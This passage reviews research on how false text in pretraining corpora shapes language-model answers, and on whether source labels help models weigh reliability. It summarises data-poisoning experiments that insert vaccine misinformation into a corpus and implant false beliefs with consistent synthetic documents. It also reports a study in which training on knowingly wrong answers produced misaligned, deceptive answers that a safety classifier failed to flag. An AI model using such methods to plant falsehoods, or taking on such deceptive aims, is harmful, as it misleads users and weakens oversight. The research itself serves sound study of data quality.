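Researchers more often use a pairwise test, which compares the correct answer with a single wrong one. This can be misleading. Suppose an error could take ten equally likely forms, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. The correct answer wins every pairwise comparison by ten to one, even though the wrong answers together are just as likely.

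| Parameters | Random errors, pairwise wins | Random errors, share | One false rule, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against random errors was nine points higher than frequency alone would produce. The pairwise test made this advantage look about four times as large. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct answer had no advantage at any model size. Its share was slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among problems whose correct and false solutions were equally long, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

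Small models assign some probability to solutions that never appeared in their training text, so their low shares with random errors don't mean that they rated wrong answers as more likely than correct ones. On a related corpus with no errors, the correct answer's share was 99.7% for the largest of the four models but 64.1% for the smallest. On a second maths corpus, with fewer possible wrong answers per problem, the advantage over random errors appeared from 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

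Krestnikov also trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct answer's share was 54.5–56.8% against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against one false rule. In a third version, a digit in the problem determined which wrong answer the corpus gave, so the model could learn to predict the error, and the share fell to 43.1–44.7%. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer the corpus had used, with 65% of their combined probability in a model with 474 million parameters, so the fall doesn't prove that the models came to favour the false answers. They may instead have become less sure of the arithmetic.

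One false rule didn't fit the pattern. It altered only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct. The correct answer's share against it fell from 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters to 55.6% at 86 million. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this.

The paper's title refers to an explanation that its author no longer claims to have demonstrated. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it. A model can store a single false rule in little space, but it has to memorise thousands of unrelated errors one by one. Training might therefore favour the truth over scattered errors because the truth is more compact. If so, wrong answers should also be at a greater disadvantage when the false rule behind them is more complicated.

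Two experiments that at first seemed to confirm this don't support it. When the wrong answers came from two false rules instead of one, the correct answer's pairwise wins rose from 47% to 79%, but its share stayed at 48%, so the apparent gain came entirely from splitting the wrong answers between two rules. In the other, Krestnikov increased the number of constants in a false rule from one to 64. The theory predicted that the correct answer's share, measured against all the wrong answers the rule could give, would rise, but at 86 million parameters it fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. The deciding factor may be whether a model can predict the wrong answer from the question, though his experiments don't settle this.

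The results come from small models trained on computer-generated maths, and half of the solutions in the main corpora were wrong. The best evidence from ordinary prose comes from 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs in which Krestnikov replaced names by a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on an even mix of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true version in 45.9–48.7% of pairs, so they again showed no preference for the truth. He couldn't run a fair comparison with random replacements, because each paragraph had too many possible false versions to count. He makes no claims about commercial models.

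### Two corpora with the same error rate

Even so, the results suggest that the claim error rate doesn't fully measure how much harm a corpus can do. Suppose two corpora each state 1,000 facts 100 times. In the first, four statements of every fact are wrong, each in a different way. In the second, 950 facts are always right, but 80 of the 100 statements about each remaining fact repeat the same myth. Both corpora contain 4,000 false claims out of 100,000, an error rate of 4%. A model that gives the most common answer would get all 1,000 facts right after training on the first corpus, but only 950 after training on the second.

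This example doesn't require the model to have a preference for the truth. Scattered errors split the probability among many wrong answers, so any one of them is rarely the most likely answer. This makes the pairwise test a poor measure of preference, but it helps someone who asks the model a question. When Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models wrote out solutions to test problems, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right and those trained with a false rule got 35.5%.

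The difference between random errors and a single false rule was also clear when wrong answers outnumbered right ones. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer still had a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would give. When the wrong answers all came from one false rule, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs if such answers made up 60% of the solutions, and in 90% if they made up 80%.

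Popular misconceptions are systematic errors, because thousands of people write down the same wrong answer. The false rules in these experiments produce a different wrong answer for each problem, but those errors are also consistent with one another, so they don't cancel out. An auditor should therefore report how often the false claims in a sample recur in the corpus. If 80 of 2,000 sampled claims are false, the auditor could search the corpus for each of the 80 and calculate its support ratio. A misspelt surname that occurs once would matter little, but a false claim repeated on most pages about its subject would be a priority even if the overall error rate were low.

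### How the dose affects the answer

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested how a model's answers change with the proportion of false text it was trained on. They paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible falsehood, such as the tiger, rather than the cheetah, being the fastest animal. They wrote both versions in many styles, including news reports, encyclopedia entries and forum posts. They then continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, only on text about these facts.

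| False share of the added text | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

Between a quarter and a third of the answers typically matched neither the true nor the false version, and that share changed little as the proportion of false text rose. The added text mostly replaced correct answers with false ones and didn't make the models more hesitant. Answers about individual facts tended to change suddenly after long periods of stability. When the text was entirely false, answers had visibly shifted after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

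Every added passage took a side, so the false share here is the support ratio of the new text. The correlations with medical claims were weak, but this experiment gives causal support for the idea that a model's answers follow that ratio. It doesn't show that the ratio matters more than the number of false passages, since both rose together. A clearer test would hold the number of false passages constant and vary only the number of true ones. The models had learned the correct facts in their original pretraining, which may explain why even entirely false added text didn't make every answer false.

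The number of documents also matters, at least when the false text contradicts what a model has already learned. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents that described a world in which a false statement was true, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model typically began to adopt a falsehood after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. Blatantly false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, took more documents.

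These documents were designed to agree with one another, and that agreement mattered. The researchers started with poor documents that were vague and sometimes contradicted the invented account, and had another model revise them. Making the documents more consistent and direct greatly increased the model's acceptance of the falsehood, while making them look more realistic had much less effect. Replacing fictional people and institutions with well-known, credible ones made no difference. A model could therefore come to accept a myth from many consistent blog posts, even if none cites a respected source.

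The two studies disagree about which facts are easiest to overwrite. Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for common, concrete facts than for specialised ones, whereas Slocum and colleagues found basic scientific knowledge the hardest to change. The false claims each study used may explain the difference. "Tiger" is a believable wrong answer to a question about the fastest animal, but an inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with much of the other physics the model has learned.

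### Medical misinformation at a very small dose

Alber, Yang and colleagues published the best-known experiment on false medical text in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They inserted AI-generated medical misinformation into the Pile, a widely used open corpus, and trained models on the result. The figures here are secondhand. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper as finding a 4.8% increase in harmful content after 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus.

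According to TechSpot, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information even at this dose. At larger doses, models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the researchers hadn't targeted. The two percentages measure different things, and neither news report gives the error rate of a model trained on the original corpus, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect. NYU Langone, the medical centre whose researchers led the work, calls the increase in the risk of medical harm significant.

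A dose of 0.001% can't be compared directly with the 10% or more in Churina and colleagues' experiment, because the two percentages have different denominators. If text about vaccines made up 0.01% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, it would contain ten million tokens. Replacing a million of them with false text would change only 0.001% of the corpus but make a tenth of the vaccine text false. A share of the whole corpus can therefore badly understate how much of the text on one subject is wrong.

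The amount of false text added is also close to what web data already contains. Dolma has an estimated 46,000 documents that support a link between vaccines and autism, or about 1,500 per 100 billion tokens. These may do less harm than articles written purely to mislead, because Dolma has twice as many documents that oppose the link and some of the supporting ones may mention it only in passing. Still, the comparison suggests that this kind of effect can occur without an attacker.

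According to NYU Langone, the most popular open medical benchmarks couldn't detect the models that had trained on misinformation. This is plausible because a broad medical exam has few questions about any one vaccine myth. Similarly, in Churina and colleagues' study, six of eight comparisons across TruthfulQA and a test of alignment with human preferences showed no significant change, even though some of the models now gave false answers to more than half of the questions about the 52 facts.

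Training on the false text sharply lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, while similar training on accurate text lowered them only modestly. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores on a logic test rose, which is hard to connect with false facts about animals and chemistry. Scores on broad benchmarks can evidently rise or fall after such narrow training, so a stable or rising score is poor evidence that the text was accurate.

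### Effects that direct questions miss

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that even asking a model about the particular facts can give the wrong impression of what it will do with a falsehood. They further trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on statements about capital cities. For 11 countries, one copy of each model received 1,000 extra statements of a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and a control copy received 1,000 extra statements of the true one.

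The researchers then used the models' answers in a guessing game played on a board of eight cities, including the true and the false capital. The model doesn't see the board, but answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers and can correct for one mistake. Since the rule never changes, any difference in the two copies' results comes from their answers.

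| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False capital chosen in game, control | False capital chosen in game, false training | Game accuracy, control | Game accuracy, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

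When asked directly, all eight models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, training on the false text made them choose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. It also led to other mistakes, because answers that partly fit the true capital and partly fit the false one can point to a third city. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26 points, although it chose the false capital only ten points more often.

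The falsehoods may have had so little influence on the game partly because the training text was narrow. In the two smallest models, at least, the false statements used only five sentence patterns, which resemble the direct questions much more than the game's questions. Slocum and colleagues found that making their documents more varied, while keeping the total at 40,000, hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly increased the use of the falsehood in indirect tasks, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. People retell popular myths in many ways, so a myth from the web may influence a model's reasoning more than these repetitive sentences did.

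Passing a direct test didn't rule out harm either. After 500 false statements per country, the two smallest Qwen2.5 models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed a correct choice to the false capital. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they accounted for 12 of 18. Two truthfully trained copies of the same model differed in this way in only about three games at the smaller size and one or two at the larger.

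The test missed this because it recorded only which capital had the higher probability, not by how much. For the facts that the smaller model still got right, the true capital's lead in log-probability per token had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15, so the model had gone from nearly certain to almost evenly divided.

Training a model to give answers that it still represents as false can also make it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. They then asked it unrelated questions and counted the misaligned answers, meaning those that suggest harmful or deceptive aims. With the maths training data, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% for the mildest errors to more than 60% for the most absurd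 ones. The finetuned model wrote false answers to open questions, but in multiple-choice tests it still gave the true answers a higher probability.

The team also trained models on false versions of 12 recent events. For 11 of the events, the model became more misaligned when the training text instructed it to assert the false version than when the text described a coherent world in which that version was true. Misalignment was highest where the model's internal activity still distinguished the true version from the false one. Filtering for harmful content would not have helped, since Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any of these false datasets.

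This is a reason to be careful with factual updates, but it is little evidence about the effects of ordinary web errors. Finetuning on absurd answers had the strongest effects, while the mildest errors left misalignment at 4%. During pretraining, many falsehoods appear before the model has learned the truth, so they may not contradict anything it has already learned.

### Remembering the story but not the number

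Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts stated that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers further trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from the false posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They trained other copies of the model on corrected versions of the posts or on unrelated text.

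Each condition had three training runs, and each resulting model answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings, which gave 36 answers per condition. The models trained on the false posts asserted in 15 answers that police had arrested people for arson. Those trained on the corrected posts did so in three answers, and those trained on unrelated text did so in one. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the original number of arrests, 183. Others mentioned 13 or 133, so an auditor who searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

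To separate the two errors, the researchers wrote passages that combined either number with either description. When the passages gave the correct number but called the charges arrests for arson, 58% of the answers repeated the claim about arrests. When the passages gave the wrong number but described the charges correctly, no answers repeated that claim, though 42% contained the number 183. Each percentage comes from only 12 answers, but two annotators who didn't know the training conditions agreed on all of them. The result supports splitting documents into atomic claims, because a verifier that checked only the number of people would have missed the wrong description, which the model repeated more often than the wrong number.

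### Whether accurate text repairs the damage

If a developer discovers false text after training, further training on data without it may not undo its effect. Tian and Rizoiu took Qwen models that had been trained on false capitals for some countries and continued training them on text that didn't mention those countries. The number of answers naming the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

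Training on the correct capitals worked better, at least when the researchers asked the models directly. In one experiment where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. But they scored only 10.8% in the game, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Most of their errors no longer involved the false capital, and their answers were almost random. Models that had seen only true statements before the same correction scored 88.4%.

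The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones. This mix is closer to the web, where most falsehoods coexist with accurate text. After correction, models trained on this mix preferred the right capital in 98.8% of comparisons and scored 82.7% in the game. Both experiments had only three runs on small models, and the false statements were far more concentrated than in a normal corpus.

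## Labelling sources instead of removing them

A developer whose audit turns up doubtful text can label its source instead of removing it. A source label is a short text at the start of a training document that names the document's website or describes the kind of source. People read a medical encyclopedia and an anonymous forum differently, but ordinary pretraining presents both as plain text. With labels, a model might learn which sources tend to repeat myths and rely on the others when it answers.

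### How a label enters the training

The training procedure puts the label before the document and computes the loss on the document's tokens only:

loss = −Σ log *P*(*xᵢ* | *T*, *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

Here *T* is the label and *xᵢ* is the document's *i*-th token. The model can use the label to predict the text but isn't trained to predict the label. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that including the label's tokens in the loss made models slightly worse. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes labelling the training text by content type, language, domain and source. The developers included the labels in the loss at first and left them out at a later stage.

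The knuckle-cracking example, in which 70 of 100 passages end with arthritis, shows why labels could help. Suppose 80 of the passages come from forums, where 68 have the false ending, and 20 come from medical sites, where two do. With labels, the model can give the false ending a probability of 0.85 on forums and 0.1 on medical sites, which cuts the lowest possible average loss from 0.61 to 0.40. The model can therefore reduce its loss by learning that medical sites mostly reject the myth.

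But a question without a label gives the model no reason to answer like a medical site. A model that had learned only the frequencies would fall back on the overall mix, 0.7. Labels should therefore help mainly if the developer adds a good one to the question, or if the model learns to favour reliable sources by default.

### MeCo: website names for most of the training

Gao and colleagues call their method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90% of training, each document starts with its website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org. For the last 10%, the model trains on documents without names, so that it also works on questions without them. A model that saw names throughout training averaged 50.3 on ten tests when the questions had no names, compared with 55.7 for standard training.

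With the full method, a 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7. That is one point above standard training on the same 160 billion tokens, and equal to standard training on 240 billion. The effect on TruthfulQA is much less consistent:

| Parameters | Corpus | Standard training | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | DCLM-baseline | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM-baseline | 35.2 | 38.5 |
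| 3 billion | DCLM-baseline | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion | DCLM-baseline | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |

Across the four sizes trained on DCLM-baseline, the average change is almost exactly zero. Only the gain on C4 is clearly larger than the sampling error for 817 questions. The model trained with names throughout scored 41.0, higher than any model in the table, but it did worse than the standard model on all nine other tests, and far worse on two. This is another sign that a high TruthfulQA score from a small model can reflect poor learning.

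A user can also put a website's name before a question to steer the answer. On CommonsenseQA, the MeCo model scored 54.7 with no name, 60.9 with factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6 with 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Invented names can also help. Gao and colleagues made one up for each of ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com, and the model's average rose from 56.7 to 57.2. For TruthfulQA they used factcheckfun.com, which raised the MeCo model's score by 1.6 points and the standard model's by 1.9, so this gain doesn't depend on training with labels. A model can learn what sort of writing to expect from the many web addresses that appear in ordinary web text.

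### Scrambled names and other labels

To test whether the names themselves mattered, Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string. All Wikipedia pages still shared a label, but it no longer contained the word "Wikipedia". The average score was again 56.7. Labels giving each document's topic, such as "technology leader biography", did almost as well, at 56.6. Labels with only the end of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2. The benefit therefore seems to come from grouping similar documents, and the meaning of the name seems to matter little.

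A model could still learn that documents labelled "7dsjuj3a" are usually accurate, just as a reader can learn to trust an unfamiliar newspaper. But the experiment gives no evidence of this, since topic labels worked about as well as source labels.

Other teams disagree about which labels help. For *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. Full web addresses raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt contained five worked examples, but only to 46.9 when it contained none. Labelling documents with FineWeb-Edu's quality scores or with topics didn't help, and neither did MeCo's recipe. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that fine-grained quality scores worked as well as addresses, though using both together brought no further gain. Coarse quality scores had no noticeable effect. If that holds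 generally, a simple "reliable" or "unreliable" label may be too crude.

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from labelling documents on a five-step scale from "low" to "high". A language model rated each document on five qualities, including "Fact Density / Accuracy", and combined the ratings into an overall score. In a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, labelling the maths and code documents raised the average test score from 43.1 to 48.7. The largest gains were in maths and code, and the tests didn't cover misconceptions. The label also reflects writing style and educational value, so the result can't show what an accuracy label would do alone.

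### KoCo: labels for the kind of source

In KoCo, Li and colleagues replaced the website's name with a three-part label. The first part gives the type of source, such as academic, government, media or personal, and the second gives the type of content, such as news, opinion or reference. The third, stability, describes how long the information is likely to stay valid, from "ephemeral" for stock prices to "evergreen" for mathematics. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, assigns the labels after reading each page and its address.

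After 8 billion tokens of further training with these labels, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 36.61 on TruthfulQA when the questions had no label, compared with 35.24 after the same amount of ordinary training. Smaller models that Li and colleagues trained from scratch had mixed results. The labelled 0.3-billion-parameter model was five points ahead after 8 billion tokens, but in a longer run it was two points behind after 24 billion. The labelled 0.6-billion-parameter model was six points behind after 8 billion tokens.

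Adding different labels to the questions changed the 1.6-billion-parameter model's score more noticeably:

| Label added to the question | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Short-lived opinion from a personal page on x.com | 34.75 |
| Short-lived opinion from the 4chan community | 35.07 |
| Short-lived discussion from the Reddit community | 35.35 |
| None | 36.61 |
| Lasting instructions from official academic documents | 37.89 |
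| Lasting instructions from a published official FAQ | 40.39 |

### Reliability or style

Li and colleagues conclude that the model has learned which kinds of source are reliable. The order of the scores fits that conclusion, and the 5.6-point gap between the top and bottom labels is probably not due to chance. The 3.8-point gain over no label is less certain, because it is below the 4.7 points needed for statistical significance in a simple comparison on 817 questions.

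A change of style could produce the same order. TruthfulQA has the same question-and-answer format as an FAQ page. FAQ pages often correct mistaken beliefs, so an FAQ label may make the model more likely to begin with "no", an opening more common among the test's true answers than its false ones. The academic label did 2.5 points worse than the FAQ label, which would be odd if the model were responding to reliability alone. The labels also change source, content and stability together, so the separate effect of each factor is unknown.

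Li and colleagues report that the model's internal activity separated 20 factual statements from 20 opinions more clearly than a standard model's did. But telling facts from opinions is different from telling true statements from false ones, since most myths are phrased as facts.

Steering with labels may also be unreliable. Gao and colleagues found that adding a website's name to the prompt raised their model's TruthfulQA score from 38.5 to 40.1, but when Li and colleagues tested the released model, adding a name lowered the score slightly, from 36.33 to 36.09. A more convincing test would change only the source part of the label and use true and false answers with equal numbers of negations.

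KoCo was also tested only on models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger. Its labels are noisy too. Qwen3-4B agreed with Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 on 81.8% of source labels, 82.6% of content labels and 75.5% of stability labels. If the disagreements were independent, all three labels would match for only about half of the documents. But Li and colleagues got similar results with an even smaller labelling model, so the method seems to tolerate some noise.

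### Learning which source to trust

An artificial task provides better evidence that models can learn about reliability. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

1. The model saw definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and questions with answers, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as source labels. Definitions with the first label always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second label never did.
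2. The model saw definitions of new aliases with both labels, but no questions about them.

The researchers then asked about the new aliases. The model answered in line with the definition more often when the definition had the first label. Nothing in the second stage favoured either label, so the model must have learned during the first stage to take in more from one source than from the other. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how to learn from later text. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs. It first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was larger in bigger models.

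When each label was right only half the time, the model ignored the labels and relied on whether a definition agreed with the answers. When the first label was right 95% of the time, the model took in false definitions with that label more readily than true definitions from the unreliable source. A source's record of accuracy can therefore help its occasional errors spread. For unexplained reasons, when the researchers asked directly for the person's name, the model did better on definitions with a completely new label than on those with the reliable one.

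Real text is much messier than these definitions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could look reliable to a model simply because many documents agree with them. Signs of credibility inside a document also seem to have little influence. When Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in a model, removing all mentions of institutions and other marks of authority from the training documents made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language did make the model somewhat less likely to accept the falsehood, which again suggests that style matters.

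### Truthful personas

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that a model can learn to tell truth from falsehood even without labels. Accurate writers share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could group them into a "truthful persona", work out from a question which persona fits, and answer accordingly.

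One experiment tested this idea with arithmetic. Every equation began with the name of an invented speaker, and each of the four operations had a true meaning and a false one, so "3 op 2" might equal 5 for an accurate speaker and 1 for an inaccurate one. In one version of the training data, two speakers were mostly right about all four operations and a third was mostly wrong. In the other version, each of the three was right about only two operations. Both versions also included other speakers who used only three of the operations, and the model had to predict their answers for the fourth.

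In the first version, the model gave mostly true answers about the fourth operation for a new speaker who had been right about the other three. In the second version, it tended to give false answers for the same speaker, because the original speaker most similar to the new one was wrong about the fourth operation. Each speaker's name acted as a source label, so the experiment suggests that such labels carry over to new subjects only if sources that are accurate on one subject tend to be accurate on others. A website with accurate articles on vaccines and inaccurate ones on fluoride weakens that pattern.

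The evidence from real language is weaker. Joshi and colleagues finetuned the chat model Alpaca on true answers to most of TruthfulQA's questions, and the share of truthful answers to the remaining questions rose from 32% to 58%, an effect that finetuning on ordinary trivia didn't have. But on 83 misconceptions from another test, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. The researchers acknowledge that much of the first gain may come from learning the patterns of TruthfulQA's answers, and that the features of a truthful persona may be superficial.

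### Knowing that a source is bad and using it anyway

Even a model that can rank sources may not act on the ranking. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters, in the style of sources from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. Every document had a web address or "unknown" as its source, and the instructions were to ignore untrustworthy sources. The models had three tasks: decline to answer when the only relevant source is a bad one, choose between contradictory good and bad sources, and write a summary without using facts from the bad source. The table gives error rates where the bad source was 4chan and the good one, if any, was *Britannica*.

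| Model | Decline to answer | Choose between sources | Write a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |

When asked, all the models could identify the better sources. They mostly favoured the better source when two disagreed, but did not discount a bad source when it was the only one available. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included a warning that fan fiction called for caution, but its summary still included a grant programme from the story.

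These models are from 2024 and 2025, but later work found similar problems. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site gave a particular figure. The models changed their answers by about the same amount whether the site was reliable or not. A site's popularity had roughly twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were no better at weighing sources. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that two models answering multiple-choice questions moved substantially towards a hint even when the prompt stated that the hint's source was right 0% of the time.

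All these tests use documents or hints in the prompt, so they don't measure how models treat sources during pretraining. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that including website names in the pretraining data might help, but this is untested. The results do show that developers can't assume a model will discount a source just because it can recognise that the source is poor.

### What labelling and removal need from an audit

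Removing text requires a developer to judge every document before training starts, whereas labelling it by website requires no such judgements because the address comes with the page. An audit would then only need to find out which labels go with accurate text. An auditor could stratify a sample by label and estimate the claim error rate for each, with a tiny fraction of the work of checking the whole corpus. None of the labelling experiments did this, and their designers instead chose the "reliable" labels by judgement.

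The knuckle-cracking example can show what happens when the labels are wrong. Say that the labelling model mistakes ten of the forum passages with the myth for medical pages. The medical label now covers 30 passages, 12 of them false. If the model reproduces the frequencies exactly, it gives the false ending these probabilities:

| What the developer does | Correct labels | Ten passages mislabelled |
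|---|---|---|
| Keeps all text, adds no label to the question | 70% | 70% |
| Keeps all text, adds the medical label to the question | 10% | 40% |
| Removes all text labelled as forum | 10% | 40% |

For this myth, labelling works as well as removal if the question has the right label, and it fails by the same amount when the labels are wrong. It doesn't help if the question has no label. The few direct comparisons found differences too small to show which method is better. On TruthfulQA, the models that Gao and colleagues and Li and colleagues trained on labelled text beat the ones they trained on selected text by about a point or less.

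Labelling and removing a source differ more in their effect on the rest of its text. A forum that repeats a myth about knuckles may also have the best available advice on repairing a washing machine, which a developer would lose by deleting the forum. Removing only the false passages would reduce this loss. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that filtering individual tokens removed medical knowledge as effectively as filtering whole documents, with less damage to other abilities. With enough training, token filtering could also work despite many labelling mistakes. But that filter only had to recognise medical text, which is much easier than recognising false text.

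Unlike removal, labelling leaves the myth in the model. In Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the model's internal activity contained both the true and the false answer, whichever speaker it was imitating. A user could draw out the false one by using the wrong label, accidentally or on purpose. But keeping bad text may also have benefits. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models with more toxic text in their pretraining represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to suppress afterwards with less loss of other abilities. It is unknown whether this also holds for falsehoods, which are usually harder to recognise than insults.

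Labelling also makes some mistakes easier to correct. If a later audit finds that government pages in the corpus are more accurate than FAQ pages, the developer can change the label added to each question without retraining the model. If the developer had deleted the government pages, they would have to restore them and train again.

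## Why accurate text still leaves errors, and what happens to calibration

Removing a false passage or labelling its source can only help with falsehoods in the corpus. A model trained on error-free text would still make false statements, because it has to assign probabilities to things the text never mentions. Two theoretical papers derive a minimum error rate from this idea.

### Facts that the corpus never mentions

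Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. Their proof makes these assumptions:

- Every statement in the corpus is true, and each document contains at most one fact.
- The documents are independent draws from a source that doesn't change.
- The facts follow no pattern, so those in the corpus give no clue about the missing ones, and no missing fact is much likelier than the rest.
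- Plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths.

The bound applies to a model calibrated to its corpus. Roughly, this means that if the model assigns the same probability to each statement in a group, those statements should appear in new text from the same source with that probability on average.

Suppose a fifth of the facts in new text are missing from the corpus. A calibrated model then has to assign about a fifth of its probability to statements that aren't in the corpus. The corpus doesn't show which of these are true, and almost all the plausible candidates are false, so most of that fifth goes to false statements.

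Nobody can count the facts that a corpus lacks, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of statements. If many facts have turned up only once, many others that are just as rare have probably not turned up at all. The simplest version of Kalai and Vempala's bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

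false share of output ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of documents. For lunches the third term is negligible, because false lunch reports vastly outnumber true ones. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, so this version guarantees almost nothing.

### The birthday example

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a bound that does work for birthdays. It also covers questions and the answer "I don't know":

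error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

In this formula, *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears only once, *w* is the number of wrong answers per question, and *δ* is a measure of miscalibration. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the corpus, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

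The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. Suppose a corpus states birthdays 100 million times. It gives 20 million people's birthdays once each, and the other 80 million statements cover 10 million people, an average of eight per person. Two thirds of the people appear only once, but *s* is 20/100, or 20%. The second term subtracts 0.5 points and the third 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18% wrong. With only a million statements, the third term would be 11.8 points and the guaranteed minimum would fall below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as about *s*, so for a large corpus the lowest error rate such a model can achieve is close to 20%.

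The model may have memorised the birthdays of people who appear once in the corpus, so its errors needn't be about them. Counting these people gives an estimate of how often a question will be about somebody the corpus never mentions. The estimate assumes that the people users ask about are drawn from the same distribution as the people in the corpus, which won't be exactly true of real users.

### From recognising true statements to generating them

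Kalai and colleagues reach their result by linking generation to a yes-or-no test. Half of the test consists of true statements from the source, and half consists of random plausible errors. Any language model can take the test, by accepting a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. With *V* as the number of valid statements, the link is:

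error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − *V*/*E* − *δ*

The proof is short:

1. Every error that the model accepts has a probability above 1/*E*. If it accepts 5% of the possible errors, it gives them more than 5% of its probability and will generate them at least that often.
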